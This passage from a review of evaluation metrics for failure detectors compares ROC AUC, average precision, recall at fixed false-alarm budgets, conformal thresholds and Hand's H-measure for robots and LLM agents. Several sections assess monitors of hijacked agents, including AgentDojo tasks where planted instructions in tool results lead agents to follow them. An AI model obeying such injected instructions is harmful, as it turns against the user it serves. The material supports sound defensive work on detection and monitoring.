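Abbasi and colleagues calculated these precisions with the formula above rather than measuring them in real traffic. The calculation assumes that the score distributions of hijacked and harmless runs stay the same as attacks become rarer, which must also hold for ROC AUC to be independent of prevalence. The results also come from the team's own fairly simple detectors and one released monitor, so the audited detectors might do better. A higher ROC AUC did improve precision. A recurrent network that read the sequence of tool calls had a ROC AUC of 0.936 and a precision of 0.238 at a 2% attack rate, which is still about three false alarms for every correct one.

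### Which ranking mistakes matter

These examples show that a detector can have a high ROC AUC and low precision. Many researchers have concluded from this that AUPRC is the better measure for comparing models whenever positives are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this conclusion doesn't follow and isn't true in general.

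Their argument starts by writing the two areas in a similar form. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen failure, $F(t)$ the false-positive rate with the threshold at $t$, and $A(t)$ the share of all rollouts that raise an alarm at that threshold. Then

$$\text{ROC AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[F(t)],$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F(t)}{A(t)}\right].$$

The first equation restates the pair count, because $F(t)$ is the share of successes that outscore a given failure. The second follows from the definition of precision. False alarms make up $(1-\pi)F(t)$ of all rollouts and all alarms make up $A(t)$, so the precision at $t$ is $1-(1-\pi)F(t)/A(t)$. AUPRC is the average of this precision over the failures.

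The only differences are the division by $A(t)$ and a factor for prevalence, which is the same for every detector on a given test set. $A(t)$ is small at high thresholds because few rollouts raise an alarm, so a successful rollout with a very high score lowers AUPRC more than one with a middling score.

The eight-rollout example has two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. The success at 0.8 is just above the failure at 0.7, and the success at 0.5 is just above the failure at 0.4. The table gives the gain from swapping each pair. In the last column, each success appears ten times, and the failure moves above all ten copies.

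| Correction | Gain in ROC AUC | Gain in average precision, 5 successes | Gain in average precision, 50 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure at 0.7 moves above success at 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.111 | 0.278 |
| Failure at 0.4 moves above success at 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.050 | 0.033 |

McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting any such pair of neighbours adds the same amount to ROC AUC but adds more to AUPRC if the pair is higher in the ranking.

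They conclude that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter to the user, not on prevalence. If nobody has decided how to use a detector, there is no reason to value correcting one mistake over another, which favours ROC AUC. They also prefer ROC AUC when missing a case would do great harm, as in early cancer screening. The threshold will then be low, and changing the order of patients far above it won't change who gets missed. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and people will act only on the highest scores, for example when chemists choose a few molecules for laboratory tests.

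Prevalence does matter somewhat, though, because average precision emphasizes the top of the ranking more when failures are rarer. In the example, the first correction adds about twice as much average precision as the second when there are five successes, and about eight times as much when there are fifty. This emphasis may suit a team with limited time and very few real failures, since it will usually set a high threshold. But it would suit that team because its time is limited, and another team with equally rare failures might want a low threshold because missing even one would be unacceptable.

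McDermott and colleagues also found that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are common. They simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random rearrangements of the scores. Choosing by ROC AUC improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group but made it worse in the 1% group. On four real data sets, results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, but the bias grew as the difference in prevalence increased. Robot tasks also have different failure rates, so choosing a detector by AUPRC pooled across tasks could favour one that works well on the tasks the robot fails most often and poorly on the rest.

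A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better when classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 cited no source, and 144 cited Davis and Goadrich, who recommended looking at the precision-recall curve but never said that the area under it was a better measure. Despite this criticism, *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, still repeats the claim and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier.

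### Later evidence

Two other papers from 2024 defend ROC AUC on similar grounds. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani et al., 2024) uses simulations and a case study from biology to argue that the ROC curve is robust to imbalance and that critics have misread how it differs from the precision-recall curve. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no grounds for calling ROC AUC misleading, and warns against confusing how rare an event is with how serious a mistake is.

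Recent defences of precision tend to be narrower than the claim McDermott and colleagues attacked. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) correctly points out that a large number of false positives may barely change the false-positive rate when there are many negatives, and defenders of ROC AUC don't deny this. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* reports ROC AUC but uses average precision to choose between models, because a screening tool works from the top of a ranked list. McDermott and colleagues would choose ROC AUC for screening if a missed patient were the main worry. Their disagreement with the Wolff-Parkinson-White paper is about which error matters more in medical screening, which data on prevalence can't settle.

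The choice of measure affects which models rank highest. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, ranked 30 models on each of 614 data sets using several measures. Most of the data sets were fairly balanced, and on those even the two measures that disagreed most had an average rank correlation of 0.81. On the four data sets with a prevalence below 1%, many of the correlations were low. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), which compares methods for predicting missing connections in networks, also found that ROC AUC and AUPRC disagreed strongly on many networks when there were ten negatives for every positive. Neither study shows which measure gives the better ranking.

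ROC AUC usually distinguishes a real improvement in a classifier from random variation better than AUPRC does. *Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) simulated classifiers on samples of 10,000 cases. The smallest improvement that AUPRC could reliably detect was typically about 10% larger than for ROC AUC, and around 30% larger for weak classifiers of rare outcomes. AUPRC was more sensitive only for excellent classifiers, with a ROC AUC of 0.95, when prevalence was 20% or lower. Beam concluded that, under the simulated conditions, someone who ultimately cares about AUPRC should usually still search for a good model by ROC AUC.

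However, Beam's main simulation used restrictive conditions. It improved a classifier by raising the scores of all positives by the same amount. This lifts the whole ROC curve, so by Davis and Goadrich's theorem the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves must rank the classifiers the same way, apart from sampling error. The simulation doesn't test detectors whose curves cross, which are the hard ones to choose between.

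### Average precision at a stated prevalence

AUPRC depends on prevalence, so a value from a balanced test set such as *SAFE*'s doesn't apply to a robot that fails 2% of the time. This defect is simple to correct, but dividing average precision by its chance level, as *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) does, isn't enough. In the eight-rollout example, this ratio rises from 2.0 to 7.6 when ten copies replace each success, although the detector ranks failures and successes exactly as well as before.

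Siblini and colleagues instead recalculate precision for a chosen prevalence $\pi_0$. If the test set has prevalence $\pi$, with $TP$ real alarms and $FP$ false ones at some threshold, the adjusted precision is

$$P_{\pi_0} = \frac{TP}{TP + \dfrac{\pi(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}\,FP}.$$

For a balanced test set and a target prevalence of 2%, the fraction in front of $FP$ is 49, so each false alarm counts 49 times. The adjusted precision is the same as the one obtained by putting the measured recall and false-positive rate into the first formula of this section. Using the adjusted precision at every threshold gives an average precision for the prevalence $\pi_0$.

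An older method is to discard cases at random until the test set has the right prevalence. Siblini and colleagues tried both methods on credit card data with 0.17% fraud, and their formula closely matched the average of 1,000 random samples. The formula also makes better use of scarce failures because it keeps all of them. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacks to reach a 2% attack rate, and the confidence interval for the logistic regression's average precision was 2.46 times as wide.

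Their final version reports the adjusted average precision, ROC AUC and the precision at one threshold, so readers can see how well the first two predict the precision a user would get. The monitor in the table below is Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that judges after each step whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The behavioural regression is a version of the logistic regression that ignores which tools the agent called. For all four detectors, the researchers chose a threshold that caught 80% of attacks in the training data.

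| Detector | ROC AUC | Average precision at 2% | Precision at the threshold, at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.382 | 0.238 |
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 0.232 | 0.076 |
| Monitor | 0.856 | 0.089 | 0.083 |
| Behavioural regression | 0.830 | 0.152 | 0.054 |

The recurrent network is best on every measure. In the last two rows, the behavioural regression has a much higher average precision than the monitor, but the monitor has the higher precision at the chosen threshold, as its ROC AUC would suggest. This fits McDermott and colleagues' analysis, because average precision depends mostly on the highest scores, and a threshold that catches most attacks is much further down the ranking. A team that could check only a handful of sessions might do better with the behavioural regression, but one that wanted to catch most attacks would do better with the monitor, even though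 11 in 12 of the monitor's alarms would be false. Even at the right prevalence, average precision can't replace the precision at the threshold a team will use.

The target prevalence also affects which detector ranks highest. Siblini and colleagues found that a target of 50% gave rankings closer to ROC AUC's than to ordinary AUPRC's on their four data sets with very rare positives. They advise choosing the target to suit the intended use. It could be the average prevalence in past data or, to plan for the worst case, the lowest prevalence a user expects.

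A low target prevalence also calls for many successful test runs. At a target of 2%, the eight-rollout example has an average precision of 0.37, and 0.33 of that comes from the failure with a score of 0.9, which no success outscored. Adding one success with a score of 0.95 would cut the average precision to 0.04, while ROC AUC would fall only from 0.80 to 0.67. Larger test sets have a milder form of the same problem. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors read the full text of each run and raised no false alarms on the 825 runs without a hijack, mainly because AgentDrift's attacked and harmless runs came from different templates. Its measured precision was therefore 1, but 825 runs can't rule out a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. At a 2% attack rate, its precision could be as low as 0.77, and at 0.1%, as low as about 0.15.

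## The case for measuring detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

Anyone who runs a robot or agent with a failure detector can tolerate only so many false alarms, because each one stops a working machine or wastes a person's time. The most useful detector is the one that catches the most failures without exceeding the highest false-positive rate the user will accept. The detector with the highest ROC AUC may not be that one, because most of the area comes from false-positive rates far above what users normally accept.

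Suppose detector A's ROC curve runs in straight lines from (0, 0) through (0.01, 0.60) to (1, 1), where the first number is the false-positive rate and the second is recall. Detector B's curve runs through (0.30, 0.89) instead. The area under a curve with a single corner, at false-positive rate $F$ and recall $R$, is $(1 + R - F)/2$, so both detectors have a ROC AUC of 0.795. Over 1,000 runs with 20 failures, they would give very different results:

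| False-positive rate | False alarms | Failures A catches | Failures B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 12.0 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 49 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 98 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 294 | 14.3 | 17.8 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, A gives 12 real alarms and about 10 false ones. B gives just as many false alarms but, on average, fewer than one real one. B catches more failures than A only above a false-positive rate of about 23%, or about 228 false alarms.

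ROC AUC is the average recall over all false-positive rates, weighted equally, so B's lead at false-positive rates above 23% cancels A's lead at lower ones. The range from 0 to 5%, where most users would want to operate, gets only a twentieth of the weight.

Comparing recall at a fixed false-positive rate also avoids AUPRC's dependence on prevalence. If two detectors have the same false-positive rate, the one with the higher recall also has the higher precision, whether 2% or 20% of runs fail.

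Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, found a milder case of the same problem with real detectors. The language model Qwen2.5 7B answered 1,319 school maths problems and got 107 wrong. One failure score, the judge, came from asking the model to judge its own answer and reading the probability it gave to "yes". The other came from a correctness probe that used the model's activations during the same judgement. The judge had a ROC AUC of 0.873 and the probe 0.858, a difference small enough to be chance. But a person who reviewed the most suspicious 5% of answers, about 66, would find 43 of the errors using the probe and 33 using the judge. The probe's advantage shrank as the share of answers reviewed grew, and at 20% it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

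A review budget set as a share of all answers suits a team with a fixed number of reviewers, but it makes recall depend on how common errors are. On a harder set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 49.4% of its answers wrong, so reviewing 5% of them could find at most 10.1% of the errors. The probe reached that maximum, yet its recall looks poor, and it beat the judge by only 2.1 percentage points even though its ROC AUC was 0.169 higher. A false-positive budget doesn't limit recall in this way, because it is a share of the correct answers only.

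### Recall at one rate, partial area and logarithmic axes

To calculate recall at a fixed false-positive rate $\alpha$, written $R(\alpha)$, researchers set the threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of successes score above it, then measure the share of failures that also score above it. At $\alpha = 0.01$, recall is 0.60 for detector A and 0.03 for B. This number is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure recall at other false-positive rates or how many false alarms the user will get.

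The partial area under the ROC curve averages recall over all false-positive rates up to a limit:

$$\text{partial area}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} R(u)\,du.$$

Medical researchers introduced the partial area in the late 1980s to leave out the part of the curve that no clinic would use. With the false-alarm rate limited to $\alpha = 10\%$, A has a partial area of 0.59 and B has 0.15. Some authors don't divide by $\alpha$, which makes the values much smaller. With the division, a random score gets $\alpha/2$, or 0.05 here, instead of the 0.5 it gets for the full area.

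Podolinsky and colleagues use the partial area up to a false-positive rate of 40% for their robot failure detector, because they consider a detector with more false alarms than that impractical. They count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes by the time the failure begins. A partial area over such a wide range can still hide how two detectors compare at a single false-positive rate. At a rate of 30%, B catches more failures than A, but the partial area up to 30% is 0.65 for A and 0.45 for B. A's partial area is larger because it includes A's lead at lower rates, which doesn't help someone who will set the threshold at 30%.

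A third option is to show the whole curve with a logarithmic horizontal axis. False-positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the width of an ordinary plot, but on a logarithmic axis the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argued for such plots in privacy research on attacks that try to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Earlier papers had reported results equivalent to false-positive rates between 3% and 40%, which the paper considered too high to mean much in practice. One existing attack identified no training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The paper suggests recall at a rate such as 0.1% or 0.001% as a quick summary, but recommends publishing the full logarithmic curve as well.

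An ROC curve with a logarithmic false-alarm axis doesn't produce a single number for ranking detectors, and its left end is less reliable than it looks. With 980 successes, the part of the curve below a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the nine or ten successes with the highest scores.

All three methods also set the threshold using the scores from the test runs. A user has to choose a threshold before the runs take place, and so may miss the intended false-positive rate.

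### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Robotics groups often choose the threshold with conformal prediction, which requires only a sample of successful runs and no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

Suppose a team wants false alarms on at most 10% of successful rollouts and has 19 successful rollouts for calibration. It takes the highest score in each rollout, sorts the 19 values, and puts the threshold at the second highest. Now the robot completes a new successful rollout under the same conditions. Its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 2/20, or 10%. In general, with $n$ calibration rollouts and a budget of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of the highest scores, where

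$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The argument requires the new rollout and the calibration rollouts to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. It also requires the $n+1$ in the formula, which counts the new rollout along with the $n$ calibration rollouts. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the plain quantile of the calibration values without this correction, so it describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

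*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets a constant threshold for each task in much this way, at the 0.9 quantile of the highest scores. *SAFE* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) use thresholds that change during the rollout, since scores may normally start low and rise later. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* uses one group of successful rollouts to estimate the average score $\mu_t$ and the spread $\sigma_t$ at each step $t$. For each rollout in a second group, it finds the largest deviation from $\mu_t$ in units of $\sigma_t$. If $h$ is the conformal threshold for these largest deviations, the alarm threshold at step $t$ is $\mu_t + h\sigma_t$. A rollout crosses it at some step exactly when its largest deviation exceeds $h$, so the ranking argument still applies.

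The guarantee covers the whole rollout. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, prove that the chance of even one false alarm during a new successful rollout is at most the chosen budget. They also tried a simpler threshold, calibrated separately at each timestep, to which the proof doesn't apply. Their results average over budgets from 1% to 10%, or 5.5% on average:

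| Threshold | Successes with a false alarm | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13% | 59% |
| Varying, calibrated on whole rollouts | 16% | 72% |
| Varying, calibrated step by step | 35% | 91% |

Even the two thresholds with a guarantee produced more than twice as many false alarms as intended. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the researchers changed the objects and layouts in some tests to provoke failures, and they trained and calibrated the detector on the same rollouts, which violates the proof's assumptions. But thresholds used in practice may well be set with similar shortcuts.

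The guarantee also doesn't cover recall. A detector that assigns scores at random satisfies it, with alarms on 10% of successes and 10% of failures. Römer and colleagues point out that a guarantee for failures would require examples of failures, which they chose not to use because collecting them can be dangerous.

Podolinsky and colleagues did use failures to choose a threshold. Their method looks for one that meets two targets with 90% confidence: a maximum false-positive rate and a minimum share of failures caught by the time they begin. If it can't certify both, it returns no threshold. They tested it in 14 experiments that divided the data differently. For false-positive targets between 15% and 50%, it returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14. When it did return one, both targets were always met on familiar tasks. The drawbacks are that the method needs labelled failures and that even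 a 15% false-positive target is too high for many users.

### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

Even if the new rollouts resemble the old ones, the 10% in the example is an average over all the sets of 19 rollouts that the team might have collected. About one set in five gives a threshold with a true false-positive rate above 15%.

In one of Podolinsky and colleagues' comparisons, a conformal threshold on the highest score met the false-positive target on familiar tasks in only 57% to 71% of their experiments, and they warn that such methods can give a false sense of safety. These figures alone don't show that anything went wrong, because the guarantee applies to the average, and many individual experiments can exceed the target. The result on new tasks is harder to explain this way, since the threshold met the target in at most 21% of experiments. Their own method met it on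 new tasks in 40% to 86% of experiments, excluding experiments where it gave no threshold.

*SAFE* had similar trouble after calibrating thresholds on the detector's training tasks and applying them to new ones. On three of five benchmarks, the share of successful runs that raised no alarm fell below the level that calibration was meant to guarantee, and no other detector tested met that level on all five either. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists other reasons calibration may go out of date even on the same task, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot.

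*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* is more optimistic. In its plots, scores during successful rollouts looked much the same on familiar and new tasks, which suggests that the thresholds should carry over. This is reasonable evidence for its detector and tasks, but it comes from comparing score curves, and a user needs a count of false alarms on the new tasks.

The mismatch can be much worse for language-model agents. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, calibrated a monitor on agents that used Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to agents that used Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Its ranking was also close to chance, with a ROC AUC of 0.527, but recalibrating it on the Llama agents raised the AUC to 0.885.

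### How false alarms compound

A false-alarm budget needs a unit. If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each attempt at a task, and the agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} = 0.40.$$

If a detector raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless attempts and the attempts are independent, a harmless task with 20 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, since a harmless task that looks suspicious once will probably look suspicious again. With 10 attempts per task, the false-alarm rate per task could be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks cause the false alarms every time, to 50%, if no two attempts at the same task ever both raise one. Researchers therefore can't work out the rate per task from the rate per attempt, and more data on individual attempts won't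 help unless they also know which attempts belong to the same task.

To keep false alarms to 5% per task over ten independent attempts, the user would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per attempt. At that rate, Detector A's recall on a single attempt would be 31% instead of 62%. Recall per task could be higher, because the detector may have several chances to catch a failing task, but this also depends on how the attempts are related.

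The simplest remedy is to calibrate on whole tasks. The team takes the highest score over all harmless attempts at a task, just as it took the highest score over all steps of a rollout, and sets the threshold from those values. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this approach for detectors that read a language model's activations.

### Detection within a budget for language models and agents

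Gao's thresholds are stricter than ordinary conformal ones because they are meant to keep the true false-positive rate within the budget with 95% confidence, not just on average. With 100 calibration cases and a budget of 10%, an ordinary conformal threshold would be the tenth-highest score, while Gao's is the fifth-highest.

Two of the tests involved single requests. In one, the detectors had to identify high-stakes requests, and in the other they had to predict whether Llama 3.2 3B would refuse to answer. Neither a high-stakes request nor a refusal is quite a failure, but the alarms work the same way. In each test, one detector used only text and another combined text with activations. The table shows the results with a budget of 5%.

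| Test | Detector | ROC AUC | Recall | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% |
| High-stakes requests | Text and activations | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% |
| Refusals | Text and activations | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% |

On high-stakes requests, adding activations raised ROC AUC by less than 0.02 but raised recall by 26 percentage points. A reader who saw only the ROC AUCs would probably have called the two detectors equally good.

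The combined detector missed more than a third of the high-stakes requests, despite a ROC AUC of 0.957. Gao uses this to argue that a high ROC AUC doesn't ensure good detection within a small false-alarm budget. The last column weakens this argument somewhat, because the detector used far less than its 5% budget. With only 69 calibration cases, the confidence rule required the threshold to be their highest score. A less cautious threshold would have caught more high-stakes requests. Recall within a certified budget therefore depends on the amount of calibration data as well as on the detector.

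A third test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with hijacking instructions planted in the tool results. The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B and made ten attempts at each case. After the agent had read the planted instructions, the detectors had to predict whether it would follow them. The agent made at least one unsafe attempt in 38 cases and at least one safe attempt in 75.

One detector, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had a ROC AUC of 0.922. It caught none of the 38 unsafe cases with the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget, and four with the threshold for 10%. It raised no false alarms at either threshold, which left both budgets unused.

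This is the most striking result in the paper, but the ROC AUC of 0.922 was computed over individual attempts, while the 38 cases each combine up to ten. The main activation detector, which used only the last token of the request, had a ROC AUC of 0.803 over whole cases and caught two of the 38. Some of the gap between 0.922 and zero could therefore come from the change of unit rather than the shape of a single ROC curve.

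The number of attempts alone made a large difference. When Gao recalculated the results with a single attempt per case, the text detector caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases within the 5% false-alarm limit, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts.

With a false-alarm budget of 10%, the main activation detector raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 safe cases (18.7%), and the text detector and a combined detector each did so in 15 (20.0%). If the test and calibration cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 1 in 570. The two sets of cases therefore probably differed in some way that affected the scores, even though Gao had frozen the code and thresholds before the test.

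An overall false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate on one group of tasks. AgentDojo has several groups, one of them set in the workplace chat program Slack. At the 5% budget, both of the text detector's false alarms came from the Slack group. Its false-positive rate was 14.3% there and 2.7% overall, so a team that used the agent mainly for Slack would have gone well over the budget. Two false alarms are too few to estimate the Slack rate precisely, but a team that cares about a particular group would have to set a separate budget for it.

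Dubey's monitor uses what an operator can see from outside, such as the agent's text, its tool calls and how long each step takes, so unlike Gao's main detectors, it doesn't need access to activations. A small network learns to predict the next step of healthy runs, and the failure score builds up when the predictions are persistently wrong. The threshold comes from the highest scores in healthy runs.

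Dubey tested the monitor on AFTraj-2K, another research group's collection of 1,111 healthy and 771 failed agent runs. The ROC AUC was 0.745, but the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures at its 5% false-alarm budget, about as many as raising alarms at random on 5% of runs would have caught. On ATBench, another outside collection, which labels runs as safe or unsafe, the ROC AUC was only 0.034 higher, at 0.779, but the monitor caught 31.1% of unsafe runs at the same budget, more than six times the detection rate on AFTraj-2K.

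Dubey's explanation is that the score needs time to build up. In AFTraj-2K, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the point where they went wrong, and the monitor caught none of those. Only 53 of the 771 failed runs continued for at least nine steps after that point, and the monitor caught 51% of them. The runs that ended quickly may still have scored somewhat higher than most healthy runs, which would raise ROC AUC without setting off an alarm.

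### Whose budget?

These results are a good reason not to choose a detector by ROC AUC alone when the false-alarm budget is known. They are a weaker reason to replace ROC AUC with recall at a 1% or 5% false-alarm rate in a published comparison, because a budget chosen for one use may not suit another.

One of Gao's experiments supports both points. Gao retrained the detector for refusals to maximise the partial area up to a false-positive rate of 10%, instead of the usual objective. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but it did better at the 10% budget, where recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao repeated this with a 5% limit, and recall at the 5% budget dropped from 71.9% to 57.4%. So training for a narrow range of false-positive rates doesn't reliably help even within that range. Gao had seen the test results before trying either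 version, so the improvement at 10% needs confirming on new data.

Reasonable false-alarm budgets vary widely. The privacy researchers wanted results at 0.1% or lower, while Podolinsky and colleagues were willing to consider 40%. A high budget can make sense if an alarm only triggers another automatic check. Suppose detectors A and B pass suspicious runs to a slower, more accurate detector that can handle 300 of every 1,000 runs. A would pass on about 14 of the 20 failures, and B about 17. A paper that reported only recall at a 1% false-alarm rate would lead this user to choose A, although B is better for this purpose.

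ROC AUC doesn't solve this problem, since it gives A and B the same value. It weights all false-positive rates equally, so half of the average comes from rates above 50%, which hardly anyone would accept. For a comparison meant for many users, it is more useful to report recall at several budgets, such as 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, along with the full curve. Readers can then use the column closest to their own budget. If one detector leads in every column, the choice of budget hardly matters, but if the order changes, as it does for A and B, no single detector is best at every budget.

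## The case for weighing missed failures against false alarms

A false-alarm budget depends on how much harm the user expects from false alarms and missed failures. A user who accepts false alarms on 20% of successful runs presumably loses less from each false alarm, or more from each missed failure, than one who accepts only 1%. In decision theory, the best detector is the one with the lowest expected loss, which depends on how often runs fail and how much harm each kind of error does. ROC AUC takes no account of either, so it can't identify the best detector.

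### Expected cost per run

Suppose a missed failure costs $C_M$ and a false alarm costs $C_A$. With prevalence $\pi$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, the expected cost per run is

$$\pi(1-R)\,C_M + (1-\pi)F\,C_A.$$

Without a detector, the expected cost per run would be $\pi C_M$, so the detector saves $\pi R\,C_M - (1-\pi)F\,C_A$ per run. This assumes that a caught failure costs nothing. If it does have a cost, $C_M$ should be the cost of a missed failure minus the cost of a caught one. That difference is small when the alarm comes too late to prevent much damage.

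Lowering the threshold slightly adds some recall, $dR$, and some false positives, $dF$. This pays as long as $\pi C_M\,dR$ is greater than $(1-\pi)C_A\,dF$, so at the best threshold the slope of the ROC curve is

$$\frac{dR}{dF} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_A}{C_M}.$$

At 2% prevalence, the slope is 4.9 if a missed failure is as bad as 10 false alarms, and 0.49 if it is as bad as 100. A typical ROC curve gets flatter from left to right, so the threshold should be lower when missed failures are worse. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* calls straight lines with this slope iso-performance lines, because all points on such a line have the same expected loss. The best detector is the one whose curve reaches the highest line.

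Detectors A and B from the previous section have the same ROC AUC, with ROC curves that have corners at (0.01, 0.60) and (0.30, 0.89). Which one has the lower total cost depends on the ratio of the cost of a missed failure to that of a false alarm. The table gives each detector's total cost over 1,000 runs with 20 failures, counting each false alarm as 1 and using the threshold that minimizes the detector's cost.

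| Cost of a missed failure | Detector A | Detector B | Never raise an alarm | Raise an alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 200 | 200 | 980 |
| 49 | 402 | 402 | 980 | 980 |
| 100 | 810 | 514 | 2,000 | 980 |

If a missed failure counts as much as 10 false alarms, B's errors at its corner add up to the equivalent of 316 false alarms, and its user would do better to ignore it. If a missed failure counts as much as 100 false alarms, B is much better than A, because it misses about 2 failures and A misses 8. The two detectors are equally good when a missed failure counts as much as 49 false alarms.

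### Hand's objection to ROC AUC

ROC AUC covers all thresholds, and so averages over the different ways a user could weigh missed failures against false alarms. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that this average is unfair because it emphasizes different weightings for different detectors.

The argument uses a single number for the two costs, $c = C_A/(C_A + C_M)$. If a missed failure costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, $c$ is 0.02. Dividing the expected cost by $C_A + C_M$ gives the loss

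$$c(1-\pi)F + (1-c)\pi(1-R).$$

If the failure score $s$ is an accurate probability of failure, raising an alarm has an expected loss of $c(1-s)$ and staying silent has an expected loss of $(1-c)s$. The alarm is the better choice when $s > c$, so the best threshold is $c$ for a user who assigns a loss of $c$ to a false alarm and $1-c$ to a missed failure. Hand's proof also covers scores that aren't probabilities, by matching each threshold to the value of $c$ for which it is best.

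If $c$ is unknown, the natural step is to average the lowest achievable loss over its possible values, weighting likelier values more heavily. Hand showed that this average becomes ROC AUC when the weights are the distribution of the detector's own scores over all runs. This is like picking a run at random and using its score as both the cost $c$ and the threshold.

To see why, let $g(s)$ be the density of scores among all runs. A share $s$ of the runs with score $s$ are failures, so $s\,g(s)$ is $\pi$ times the density among failures, and $(1-s)\,g(s)$ is $1-\pi$ times the density among successes. The average loss is therefore

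$$\pi(1-\pi)\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{failures}}[F(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{successes}}[1-R(s)]\right) = 2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{ROC AUC}).$$

Both expectations equal the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, which is 1 − ROC AUC. If the ROC curve has dents, the result applies to the curve with straight lines across them.

Two detectors rarely have the same distribution of scores, so reading ROC AUC as an average loss weighs missed failures against false alarms differently for each. At 2% prevalence, A's ROC AUC puts 98% of the weight on a missed failure being as bad as 121 false alarms, and 2% on it being as bad as 0.8. B's puts 69% on 312 false alarms and 31% on 16.5. But a dropped box is equally bad whichever detector the warehouse installed. Hand compared ranking detectors this way to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who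 is taller from the numbers alone.

Hand's remedy, the H-measure, uses the same weights $w(c)$ for every detector:

$$H = 1 - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}, \qquad L = \int_0^1 \min_t\left[c(1-\pi)F(t) + (1-c)\pi(1-R(t))\right]w(c)\,dc.$$

$L_{\max}$ is the same average for a score that can't separate failures from successes, whose user can do no better than raise an alarm on every run or on none. $H$ is therefore 0 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. Hand wanted users to choose $w$ from their knowledge of the problem, but also proposed a default, the Beta(2,2) distribution, $w(c) = 6c(1-c)$, which peaks where the two errors are equally serious.

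That default suits rare failures badly. At 2% prevalence, A has an $H$ of 0.26 and B has 0.005, which makes B look worthless. B is the better detector whenever a missed failure is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm, but the default gives those cases only 0.1% of the total weight. A follow-up, *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), moved the peak of the weights to $c = \pi$, which in this example corresponds to the ratio of 49 at which A and B tie. It also conceded that the choice of weights has an "intrinsic and fundamental arbitrariness".

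Hand's example with real data is also weak evidence that the choice of measure matters in practice. It compares two models that predicted which bank customers would turn out badly. One had the higher ROC AUC (0.591 against 0.567) and the other had the higher $H$ (0.038 against 0.035). Both models were barely better than chance, and differences that small on a small data set could easily be noise.

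### The reply

*A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) accepts Hand's algebra but not the assumption that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. Users may know nothing about ROC curves, and the best threshold on old data may not be the best on new data.

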